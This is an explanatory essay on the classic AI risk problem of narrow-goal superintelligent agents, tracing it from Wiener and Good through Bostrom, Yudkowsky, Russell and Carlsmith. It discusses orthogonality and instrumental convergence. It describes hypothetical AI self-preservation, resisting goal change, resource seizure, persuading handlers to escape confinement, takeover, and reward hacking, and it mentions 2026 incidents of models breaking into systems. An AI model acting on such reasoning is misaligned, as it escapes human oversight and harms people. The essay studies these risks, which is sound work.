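# The classic AI risk problem of superintelligent agents with narrow goals

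## The problem and the terms it uses

The classic AI risk problem is that a superintelligent, rational machine could cause a catastrophe as a side effect of pursuing a narrow goal. Neither the machine nor its designers intend any harm. The designers give the machine a goal that leaves out things people care about, and the machine pursues it so effectively that it destroys those things. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) gave the best-known version, in which a machine built to make paperclips turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories. For decades, this problem was the standard case for researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm.

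In 2023 Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford University, called this problem a "long-established reference-problem" about "rational superintelligent agents that pursue narrow goals with potentially catastrophic outcomes". He wrote that the problem had been productive but needed updating because of deep learning (the training of large neural networks on data, which underlies nearly all recent AI). Engineers had by then built many specialized models, for tasks such as driving, coding and image generation, that were either not agents or agents only in a narrow sense. Language models, which learn to predict text, had become broadly capable without, in his view, seeking goals. That last point fitted the chatbots of the time better than it fits the tool-using agents that companies have since built on language models. Drexler still listed dangerous agents among the threats, and he proposed dividing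 AI work among many systems.

### What the problem assumes

The problem rests on six assumptions: that one agent dominates, that its abilities are superhuman, that it chooses rationally, that its goal stays fixed, that the goal leaves things out, and that the agent has the power to act on the world. Separating them is useful because a critic can reject one and accept the other five.

An agent is a system that chooses actions to reach goals. In the classic picture, only one agent matters, which Drexler calls the unitary-agent model. In this model, a single system holds the goals, makes the plans (possibly in a form no human can read) and carries out the actions, and people face it as a potential opponent. Bostrom thought the first superintelligence would quite possibly be "unrivalled", because its planning skill and the technologies it could invent would let it block any attempt to stop it.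 He also thought AI might go from roughly human level to superintelligence in days rather than years, leaving rivals little time to catch up. Several comparable systems might check one another, which would be a different problem.

Bostrom used "superintelligence" to mean an intellect far better than the best humans in practically every field, from science to social skills. The chess computer Deep Blue doesn't qualify because it could do only one thing, and a corporation doesn't because its parts are too loosely joined to count as one intellect. "Intelligence" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) uses it for something like skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, and that skill doesn't determine what the ends should be. The paper also defends two claims that much of the argument for the risk depends on. The orthogonality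 thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will want the same means, such as survival and resources.

Rational choice has an exact meaning in decision theory. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, with each outcome weighted by its probability if the agent takes the action:

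EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o

An expected utility maximizer picks the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average utility, weighted by probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 for certain, and leaving it yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so a maximizer takes it. If the three values are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep their order, but leaving the umbrella yields 4.4 and taking it yields 4, so a maximizer leaves it. Anyone who writes a utility function for a maximizer therefore has to get the sizes of the gaps between outcomes right as well as their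 ranking.

The theory allows a utility function to favor anything, such as giving money to charity or making paperclips, and "rational" means only that the agent consistently pursues whatever the function favors. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected that theorists first devised this abstraction as an idealized model of human decision makers, and that an intelligent machine need not fit it.

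A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with another goal. Filing a tax return, one of Bostrom's examples, is an instrumental goal for nearly everyone who does it. The classic problem assumes that the agent's final goal does not change. Bostrom argued in 2003 that an agent has no reason to change its final goal, because it judges its options by its current goals, and adopting different ones would usually make the current ones less likely to be achieved. He limited the argument to systems with a clearly identified top goal, and he doubted that humans have one.

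A narrow goal depends on only a few features of the world. Designers seldom choose a narrow goal on purpose. They cannot write down everything they care about, so they give the machine a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what they want. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models this with two reward functions, one for the designer's real preferences and one for the approximation that the agent optimizes. The paper imagines a software agent that maintains the code for an electricity grid. Its objective includes outages and passed tests but omits everything else people want from the grid or the world around it.

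*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses an office cleaning robot to illustrate two ways a proxy can fail. The robot might knock over a vase because doing so lets it clean faster. This is a side effect, a change in the world that the goal neither rewards nor penalizes. The robot might also disable its own vision so that it finds no messes. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the proxy in a way the designers did not intend. The classic problem is mainly about side effects on an enormous scale, though reward hacking can cause them too.

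A goal can be narrow without being bounded. A bounded task, such as translating one page of text, has limits on time, resources and scope, and the system stops when it reaches them. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is narrow but unbounded, because no number of paperclips completes it. Drexler argued in 2019 that systems built for bounded tasks need not seek self-preservation or extra resources, however much intelligence they apply to the task. If he is right, the classic problem arises only when the goal is open-ended as well as narrow.

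The remaining assumption is that the agent is powerful. Amodei and colleagues note that a system that only makes recommendations can do relatively little harm, whereas one that controls an industrial process can cause damage that people may be unable to correct. Bostrom doubted that confinement would hold, because a superintelligence on an isolated computer with only a text link to the outside might persuade its handlers to release it. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, described power as the last step in a sequence in which open-ended self-improvement produces a superintelligent system, which gains broad knowledge of the world, develops long-range goals, forms plans of global scope and finds effective means to carry them out. He was already using the term "reference problem-situation" then, but for the circumstances around the machine: rapid self-improvement, opaque systems,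 strong pressure to use them and no adequate solution ready.

### The river and the extra paperclip

Suppose an agent's utility function is the number of paperclips it makes, and nothing else. It has two plans. Plan A makes 1,000,000 paperclips and leaves the river beside the factory clean. Plan B makes 1,000,001 paperclips and poisons the river. The agent picks plan B because it makes one more paperclip, and it needs no malice to do so. The utility function gives the river no weight, so the agent would poison it for any increase in paperclips, however small.

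Giving the river a weight in the score would fix this case but not others like it. If a clean river adds 2 to the score, plan A wins by 1,000,002 to 1,000,001. But a plan that poisons the river for three extra clips would beat plan A, and a plan that spares the river but poisons the groundwater would still get the 2 points. Amodei and colleagues make the same point about vases. A designer can penalize breaking a vase, but a large environment holds many other things an agent could break, and it may not be feasible to list them all. An agent whose objective covers one aspect of its surroundings might cause major disruption elsewhere for "even a tiny advantage". They expect such disruption to be bad on average, because the world already reflects human preferences to some degree and a random change is more likely to make it worse than better.

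In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote that when a system optimizes something that depends on only some of the variables it can affect, it will often push the others to extreme values. In the example, the two variables are clips and the river, and the goal depends only on clips. If the plan that makes the most clips happens to keep the river clean, the agent will keep it clean, but only because that plan makes the most clips. When keeping the river clean means making fewer clips, the agent will harm the river, and as it gets better at searching for plans, it will find more ways to make extra clips by doing so.

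The agent's power affects its choice by changing the probability that a plan succeeds. Suppose plan B carries a chance p that the neighbors shut the factory before it makes a single clip. Its expected utility is then (1 − p) × 1,000,001, which drops below 1,000,000 once p exceeds about one in a million. An agent that people can easily stop would therefore leave the river alone and look well behaved, while one strong enough to push p below that would poison it. Both agents have the same goal, so the weaker one's good conduct is little evidence of what the stronger one would do.

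A bounded task also changes the comparison. If the goal is to make 1,000 clips by Friday from a given coil of wire, with no credit for more, both plans may satisfy it equally well. The agent then gains nothing by poisoning the river to make an extra clip, but its goal still gives it no reason to protect the river.

### Misuse, incompetence and merely bad outcomes

Bostrom described two ways in which a superintelligence could end up without goodwill toward humanity in general. Its creators might deliberately build it to serve only themselves, or a well-meaning team might make a big mistake in designing its goals. The classic problem covers only the mistake. The deliberate choice is a form of misuse, in which the machine does what somebody intends and the harm comes from that intention. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents the two risks as a dilemma in which either a misaligned system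 takes over in pursuit of its own goals, or people turn an aligned system, one that pursues human goals, to catastrophic ends. Solving the classic problem would not prevent misuse, and might make a powerful system more useful to people who want to misuse it.

In the classic problem, the risk comes from "extraordinary competence rather than incompetence", as Marklund and colleagues write in their paper on consequentialist objectives. A self-driving car that kills a pedestrian it failed to see is dangerous because it is bad at its job. Marklund and colleagues picture a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there. A superintelligent robot given an arbitrary reward to maximize would do everything in its power to reach states of the world that may look nothing like the present one.

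The word "accident" can blur this line because Amodei and colleagues use it for any unintended harm that results from poor design, including the classic problem. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, instead separates risks intrinsic to certain kinds of AI system from human error and malicious misuse. None of these boundaries is exact, since a badly chosen goal is also somebody's error. The classic problem is distinctive because better performance by the machine makes the outcome worse.

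*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines a scale for how bad an outcome is. An outcome is detrimental if people get less value from it than they would have if nobody had deployed the agent. It is more catastrophic the closer its value falls to that of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, such as one in which matter is arranged arbitrarily. A broken vase or a single poisoned river is detrimental but hardly catastrophic. The paperclip example explains how an agent chooses to trade away things people value, but to cause a catastrophe, the agent has to make such trades across much of the world.

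A malicious agent could do more harm than one with narrow goals. Marklund and colleagues compare the classic problem to people clearing a rainforest, who harm its animals without meaning to. This is terrible for the animals, but less so than if the people had set out to torture them.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

Bales and colleagues advise readers to take the arguments as aiming at plausibility rather than proof. Different kinds of evidence on the classic problem are useful for different questions. Thought experiments can show whether the scenario is coherent, but not whether it is likely. Philosophical arguments can establish which premises the conclusion needs. For instance, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) grants that money would help him reach many of his goals but says he still would not rob a bank. The argument for catastrophe has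 to show that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, not just that power is useful to many of them.

Theorems show what follows from stated conditions, but not how often those conditions hold. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) derives conditions under which catastrophe is possible for a wide class of alignment tests and environments. Estimating the probability of catastrophe would require knowing how likely each proxy goal is, which the model does not include. Experiments on trained models can show whether current systems hold stable goals and whether they cause harm to reach one, but only in the situations researchers thought to construct. Incidents in 2026, in which models pursuing assigned tasks broke into real computer systems, can establish that harmful pursuit of a task happens outside simulations, but there are too few cases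 to estimate a general rate. Surveys measure what AI researchers believe about the risk, which is useful only to the extent that those researchers are in a position to know.

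## Thought experiments from Wiener to Bostrom

The English writer Samuel Butler predicted in the 1860s that machines would take over. The mathematician Alan Turing applied the idea to computers in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He said that machine thinking would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He argued that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

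Turing gave reasons why machines might become more capable than people, but said little about what they would try to do. In another BBC talk that year, he mentioned turning off the power at strategic moments as a remedy.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In a 1949 essay that *The New York Times* requested but never ran, he wrote that machines would do what people asked, not what they ought to ask (Freethink, *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*). He developed the point in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener 1960).

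Wiener argued that a machine can finish a task before anyone understands how it works, so criticism may come too late to matter. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he gets no information about the position of his limbs. Similarly, an off switch doesn't help someone who doesn't know when to press it. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might go bankrupt from a stock of unsalable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

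Wiener used folk tales and fiction to show how a purpose can go wrong. In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy makes a broom carry water and nearly drowns because he does not know the charm that stops it. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200 and gets it as consolation money after factory machinery kills his son. The broom's task has no stopping point. The father's wish is limited to £200, but it does not rule out getting the money through his son's death. Wiener thought people should expect such results whenever they work with something foreign to them and do not fully communicate their purpose. He argued that if they cannot interrupt a machine, they need to know before they start it that its purpose is the one they want and not "a colorful imitation of it".

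Wiener's military example is closer to present-day AI, because the machine learns. A machine for nuclear war would have to train on a war game, since enough real wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices national survival. Automation and nuclear war were both current concerns at the time. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) reports that American manufacturers had seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later. The superpowers were also stockpiling hydrogen bombs.

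Wiener's evidence that machines could surpass their makers was a checkers program that learned from past games and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. The programmer, Arthur Samuel of IBM, replied in *Science* four months later. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and, barring a malfunction, puts out only what people have put in. Its apparent intentions, he wrote, are the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions derived from these".

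Samuel's reply addresses only part of Wiener's article. Wiener had also compared intelligent machines to clever slaves who come to dominate their masters, and a machine without a will has no motive to do that. But the bottle factory bankrupts its owner by doing what he told it to do, which doesn't require a will. Samuel even conceded an idea that later theorists built on, because a "subsidiary intention" is an instrumental goal. He gave no reason to think that programmers would foresee these intentions or approve of them.

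Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence: A Frontier of Automation* (Samuel 1962), he called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel 1981), he wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that his fears had proved "largely unjustified". In another draft of the 1981 comments, Samuel feared that recent developments would have made Wiener worry more. The computers of 1981 were too limited to test Wiener's warning, so their good safety record was little evidence against it.

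### The intelligence explosion and the Riemann hypothesis

Wiener's bankrupt factory owner could reprogram the machine. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the Second World War, described a machine that people might not be able to correct. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) quotes his 1965 argument. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. If it was not docile, people would have to correct a machine that was better than them at all the work involved in correcting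 it.

Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but his premises do not establish this. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never passes 20. If instead every redesign adds at least as much as the last, ability grows without limit. His conclusion requires something like the second pattern, but his premises allow either.

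Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, added self-improvement to the older theme of misread wishes. In *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*, Minsky (1984) expected people to stop writing detailed instructions and to show programs what they wanted through gestures and examples. He warned that the more freedom people give a servant to choose the means, the more they expose themselves to accidents. He also raised a difficulty missing from Wiener's article: "Our goals themselves are ambiguous", so there may be no well-defined wish to communicate. And if people built programs that increased their own power, "the slightest accident of careless design" could put the programs' goals ahead of human ones.

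Minsky's best-known example is usually cited from a short remark in the 2003 edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. According to them, Minsky once suggested that a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis might take over all of Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers. (The hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed, stayed open until an AI-assisted proof in November 2026.) Nobody would object to the goal, and one proof completes it, so the harm comes entirely from the means. More computing power makes a proof more likely or faster, and the program gives no value to other uses of the planet's matter. If its goal included a penalty for using resources, it would stop building computers once the penalty for another one outweighed the benefit.

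In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom used a similar case in which a superintelligence told to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. Minsky also discussed AI safety around 1990 with Drexler, whose doctoral committee he chaired.

### The textbook agent

It was easy to reply to these stories, as Samuel had, that real machines are not genies. The reply became harder to make once AI researchers adopted a definition of intelligence that fitted the stories. Under this definition, people give a machine its objectives, and the more likely its actions are to achieve them, the more intelligent it is. Russell calls this the standard model in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. He traces it back to Aristotle, who wrote that people deliberate about means and take the end as given. The later steps in his account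 are Antoine Arnauld's proposal in 1662 to maximize the expected value of outcomes, Daniel Bernoulli's concept of utility in 1738, and the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944.

The model covers many designs. A route planner takes a destination and a cost function and searches for the route that minimizes that function. A reinforcement learning system takes a reward function and learns behavior that maximizes expected reward. Control theory, operations research, statistics and economics use the same scheme, with different names for the quantity being optimized.

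The model gave researchers a way to study Wiener's warning. In it, people give the machine an objective, U, which may differ from what they want, V. The textbook agent chooses the action with the highest expected U, and V is not part of the calculation. Researchers can ask how much V people lose for a given gap between U and V, whether the loss grows as the agent becomes more capable, and whether another design would do better. Russell's proposed alternative is a machine that is uncertain about V and learns about it from human behavior. He thinks the standard definition suits people, who are entitled to pursue their own objectives, but that it was a mistake to apply it to machines.

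The model may not describe a real superintelligence well. Burden et al. point out that humans, the most generally intelligent species known, don't obviously maximize a utility function, so human-level intelligence does not require doing so.

### Yudkowsky's essays and the new institutes

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It first aimed to build safe advanced AI and only later turned to the safety problems such systems would pose. Burden et al. quote Yudkowsky's early "default scenario", in which the first AI to improve itself beyond human level potentially has "nearly absolute physical power over our world". Yudkowsky made docility, which Good had mentioned in a subordinate clause, the main engineering requirement, since nobody could count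 on repairing such a machine afterwards.

Science fiction had already explored how the obvious response, giving the machine a kind goal, might fail. Muehlhauser (2012) cites Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands* (1947), in which robots directed to serve people and guard them from harm interfere with every part of human life and lobotomize those who resist. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed a less literal target, coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, wherever those wishes agree. He meant it as a design philosophy rather than a blueprint, and he left open how much agreement would be enough.

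Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) replaces the genie with a device that makes whatever outcome its user specifies more probable. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building sets it to move her far from the building's center. The gas main explodes, killing her and throwing her body clear. The device selects outcomes only by her distance from the center, without understanding the request or having any attitude to it, and this is enough to produce the same kind of disaster as the monkey's paw. A machine can therefore be dangerous in this way even if, as Samuel observed, it has no will.

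Yudkowsky's best-known statement of an AI's indifference to people is in his 2008 essay, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*: the AI does not hate you or love you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". People in Wiener's cases suffer because they gave a bad order, whereas here they suffer because the AI can use their atoms, whether or not they gave the order.

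Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and it ran until 2024. The two institutes gave the subject salaried researchers and a shared vocabulary. Burden et al. describe a shift during this period from speculative futurism to arguments that used decision theory. Steve Omohundro's work on the "drives" of goal-seeking systems and Bostrom's two theses about intelligence and goals date from these years.

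### What the paperclip story was about

Yudkowsky mentioned the paperclip maximizer in March 2003 in a post to the Extropians, a futurist mailing list, and Bostrom used it the same year in his paper on the ethics of advanced AI. The example added the idea that the machine's goal could be worthless. People might admire a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody would regard a planet of paperclips as a success, and the machine's intelligence does not make it reconsider.

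People still disagree about how the paperclip maximizer got its goal. In the common reading, someone asked it to make paperclips. Burden et al. describe a system "tasked with" maximizing their manufacture, and the moral is the same as Wiener's, that people should be careful what they ask for. Yudkowsky has since said he meant that people were trying to give the AI some other goal, and the process that built it left it with a preference nobody chose, even by mistake, for tiny molecular shapes that happen to resemble paperclips.

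The two readings call for different remedies. A better-written objective would remove the danger if it comes from a badly chosen goal. But if training can produce a goal that nobody chose, even a perfect objective might not help, because the finished system might pursue something else. Samuel's rule that only what people put in can come out is also harder to defend on Yudkowsky's reading, because the programmers put in one goal and got another.

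The 2003 texts do not settle the matter. Yudkowsky's post was about how a machine could be highly intelligent and care only about paperclips, but he did not explain how it got that way. Bostrom called the goal "completely arbitrary", which suits Yudkowsky's reading, but he attributed the outcome to programmers making a big mistake in designing the goal system, which could fit either reading. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay is better evidence that he had the second problem in mind by then. It discusses a proposal to train machines to recognize human happiness from facial expressions. Yudkowsky asked whether a network trained on smiling faces would also accept tiny pictures of smiley faces, and whether a superintelligence built on it would fill the galaxy with them. In that case, the machine learns a goal that fits the designers' examples but isn't what they meant.

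### *Superintelligence* and *Human Compatible*

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) collected these ideas. It became a *New York Times* bestseller, and Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it. Burden et al. think the publicity may have contributed to the later growth in research and funding.

The book also tested an obvious fix to the paperclip story, asking for exactly one million paperclips and then a safe shutdown. Suppose the outcome is worth 1 if a million paperclips exist and 0 otherwise. Once it has made them, the machine is 99.9999 percent sure of its count. Counting again might raise that to 99.99999 percent, an expected gain of 0.0000009, and the goal includes no penalty for counting. So the machine counts again, then builds better counting equipment, and has a reason to turn the planet into a paperclip-counting machine. It never shuts down, because it is never certain that it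 has finished. The limits would therefore have to cover time and resources as well as the number of paperclips, as they do in Drexler's bounded tasks.

Such cases made the book easy to mock. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) recalls its "outrageous scenarios", including an AI that puts everyone in cryostasis so that this won't count as destroying them. The same review credits Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) with making the risk not sound weird. Russell did it largely by choosing goals that people have. King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, discovers too late that this includes his food, his drink and his family, and in Russell's telling dies of starvation. (In Ovid's version a god reverses the gift, which is the second chance that Good and Yudkowsky thought people might not get.)

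In Russell's cancer example, people ask a superintelligent system to find a cure as quickly as possible. Within hours it has read the medical literature and proposed millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has induced tumors in every living person, because testing the compounds on everyone at once is the fastest way to find one that works. The example avoids the objection that nobody would build a paperclip factory, since many people would pay for a machine that cures cancer. The system causes harm because its objective includes the time to a cure but omits consent and suffering, which a human doctor would consider without being told.

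Some readers doubted that such a machine would be intelligent. David Leslie, reviewing the book in *Nature*, struggled to find any intelligence in another of Russell's examples, a robot that asphyxiates humanity while removing acid from the oceans. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in *The New York Times* that general intelligence cannot exist without common sense, values and social judgment. This objection is weaker than it looks if it means only that the machine would misunderstand people, because Russell's machine could know that they object to tumors. To rule out his scenario, critics have to show that this knowledge would also make the machine care.

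### What a story can establish

Turing conceded in 1950 that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his views on machine thinking, but defended conjectures because they suggest useful lines of research. These stories similarly offer little positive evidence but can guide research. One coherent case is enough to refute a general claim of safety, such as that an obedient machine cannot be dangerous. A case can also expose an assumption. Minsky's program, for example, seizes the Earth only if it doesn't count its use of resources as a drawback, and a designer who notices this has a specific problem to work on.

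Readers of a vivid story can also overlook how many conditions it depends on. The cancer case requires that somebody build a machine this capable, give it an open-ended objective, leave out consent, let it act on the physical world, and fail to stop it for several weeks. If each condition has a 90 percent chance given the ones before it, the whole story has a 59 percent chance. At 50 percent each, the figure is 3 percent. The story gives no reason to prefer one figure over the other. Bostrom did not expect literal paperclips, but many different stories could end in the same kind of disaster, so the chance that some version comes true is higher than the chance of any single one.

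The stories also share a "brain in a box" setting, in which a single system arrives far ahead of everything before it. Their writers had little chance to check whether this was realistic, because the AI systems of the time were rudimentary. *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) is an interview in which Garfinkel questions this picture. If abilities grow more gradually, developers should see a weaker system do something like Russell's cancer trial on a small scale before any system could do it to everyone.

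## The philosophical argument from goals to catastrophe

A story like Russell's cancer cure depends on many conditions, and readers can assess them only once someone has written them down. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, did this in the form of six premises. He argued that by 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science, strategy and persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain by having power over people.
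2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems of this kind that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways because of problems with their objectives, and will do damage on the order of a trillion dollars or more.
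5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That outcome will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true, so their probabilities multiply. Carlsmith put the product at about 5 percent in April 2021 and more than 10 percent a year later, and called his estimate highly unstable.

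This argument is broader than the classic problem because it doesn't require a single dominant system, a sudden jump in ability or a utility function, and it allows for objectives that are faulty without being narrow. But it relies on the same two theses, orthogonality and instrumental convergence. It needs orthogonality because, if high intelligence brought good goals with it, safe systems would be easy to build and premise 3 would fail. Instrumental convergence supports premises 3 and 4. As Thorstad explains, theorists expect AI systems to seek power because power helps with many goals, and they expect safe systems to be hard to build because useful goals that power would not help with are hard to find.

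### Can a highly intelligent agent have any goal?

Bostrom hedged the orthogonality thesis with "more or less" and "in principle" because a very unintelligent system might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also covers only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how easily designers could give a superintelligence any particular goal, including a good one.

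One argument for Bostrom's thesis relies on David Hume's theory of motivation. Hume held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire, so learning that an action is cruel would not stop an agent that had no desire to avoid cruelty. Even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate by themselves, the thesis could still be true, because an agent might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs, or might become extremely intelligent without ever forming them.

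Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, concedes that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complex that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe. He then defends the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any remaining goal. Anyone who denies this for some goal G has to believe that no efficient algorithm for pursuing G is possible. They must also believe that a human society with huge resources, a strong motive and a million years would fail to design one, and that the society could not even pursue G effectively itself, because it would then be a capable agent with that goal. The last claim is hard to believe, given how many strange things people have worked hard at.

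Armstrong also argues from the possibility of an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. If people could build one, they could connect it to a human-level AI with goal G. The AI would use the oracle to predict the outcome of each of its options and choose the best one for G, so the two systems together would amount to a superintelligence with that goal. The options the AI considered would limit how well the pair performed, but the AI could also use the oracle to help find better ones. Anyone who denies orthogonality must therefore deny that people could build an oracle. The argument is persuasive because a prediction is equally useful for any goal.

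Some philosophers think that intelligence brings moral insight. Alan Gewirth, for example, argued that every agent must accept other agents' rights to freedom and well-being. Bostrom replies that intelligence is different from rationality in a fuller sense. He borrows a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on a Wednesday. The man may be irrational, but he could be brilliant at arranging for his suffering to fall on Tuesdays. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them, a machine could plan superbly and lack whatever it takes to understand them. The thesis claims only that such a machine is possible, and Bostrom's reply establishes that.

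Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that the case for risk uses "intelligence" in two senses, according to a summary by Bales and colleagues. Müller and Cannon accept orthogonality for skill at choosing means, which might go with any goal. But they think a machine would threaten humanity only if it had general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on its goals and change them. A machine with that ability would look for ethical coherence and might drop an arbitrary goal. So, in their view, neither sense of "intelligence" supports both orthogonality and the threat to humanity.

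Bales and colleagues answer that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without this kind of self-examination, and that there is no obvious reason to expect better of machines. Carlsmith's premises also avoid the ambiguity, because they list abilities such as planning and persuasion rather than relying on a general notion of intelligence. To refute them, Müller and Cannon would have to show that a machine cannot be good enough at those tasks to take power without also reflecting on and improving its goals.

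The AI researcher Ben Goertzel objected that whether AI is safe depends on the goals future systems actually have, which designers' intentions, training data and technical limits will all constrain. This objection is harder to answer by philosophical argument alone. Armstrong partly agrees. He says that designers will probably aim for a small region of the possible goals, and that the thesis is mainly useful for warning them that intelligence won't produce good goals by itself.

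### Why different goals call for the same means

In two 2008 papers, Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom kept the idea but disliked the word "drives", because it suggests an urge that an agent feels and might resist. He instead listed five things that agents with very different goals would have reason to pursue.

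The first is self-preservation. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, even if it places no value on its own survival. A software agent may be able to copy itself, so it may have little reason to protect any particular machine as long as something continues to pursue the goal.

Bostrom considered goal preservation even more basic, for the reason he had given in 2003 that an agent that changed its final goal would usually do less for its current one. He allowed exceptions, such as an agent that adopts the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it, or one that deletes part of its utility function because that part takes more resources to store than it is worth. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague, entirely rejects goal preservation as a convergent instrumental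 goal. It argues that an agent that drops a goal does not thereby fail to take the means to its ends, since the goal is no longer one of its ends. That may be right about what rationality requires, but the argument for risk depends only on predicting what an agent will do, and an agent deciding whether to let engineers change its goal still judges the change by its current goal.

Self-improvement helps an agent because better reasoning leads to better decisions. But it has drawbacks, and an agent with reliable advisers may not need it. Bostrom gives the sea squirt as an example of an animal that does without it. The larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. Peter Salib, cited by Bales and colleagues, objects that an AI that can't control the goals of its improved successor may see self-improvement as a risk.

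Better technology lets an agent get more of what it values from the same inputs, and resources give it more inputs. Bostrom thought a superintelligence without rivals could want unlimited resources. Once it can build a self-replicating space probe, it can colonize much of the observable universe by launching just one. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use the extra matter to build computers for planning and defenses for the planet. He expected much less resource gathering from agents that lack easy ways to do it or face competitors of similar strength.

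These reasons endanger people when the agent's goal gives people no weight. Bostrom imagined an agent that calculates the digits of pi. It cooperates with people while cooperation produces the most digits, and destroys them once it expects that to produce more.

Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim about advanced systems that plan. As early evidence, he cites an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated world. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight, yet they learned to seize blocks and lock them as barriers. They also locked up ramps, which were useful mainly to the seekers. This shows that training can produce a tendency to control resources that nobody rewarded directly. The experiment didn't test what happens when developers train against that tendency, because the experimenters had no wish to discourage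 it.

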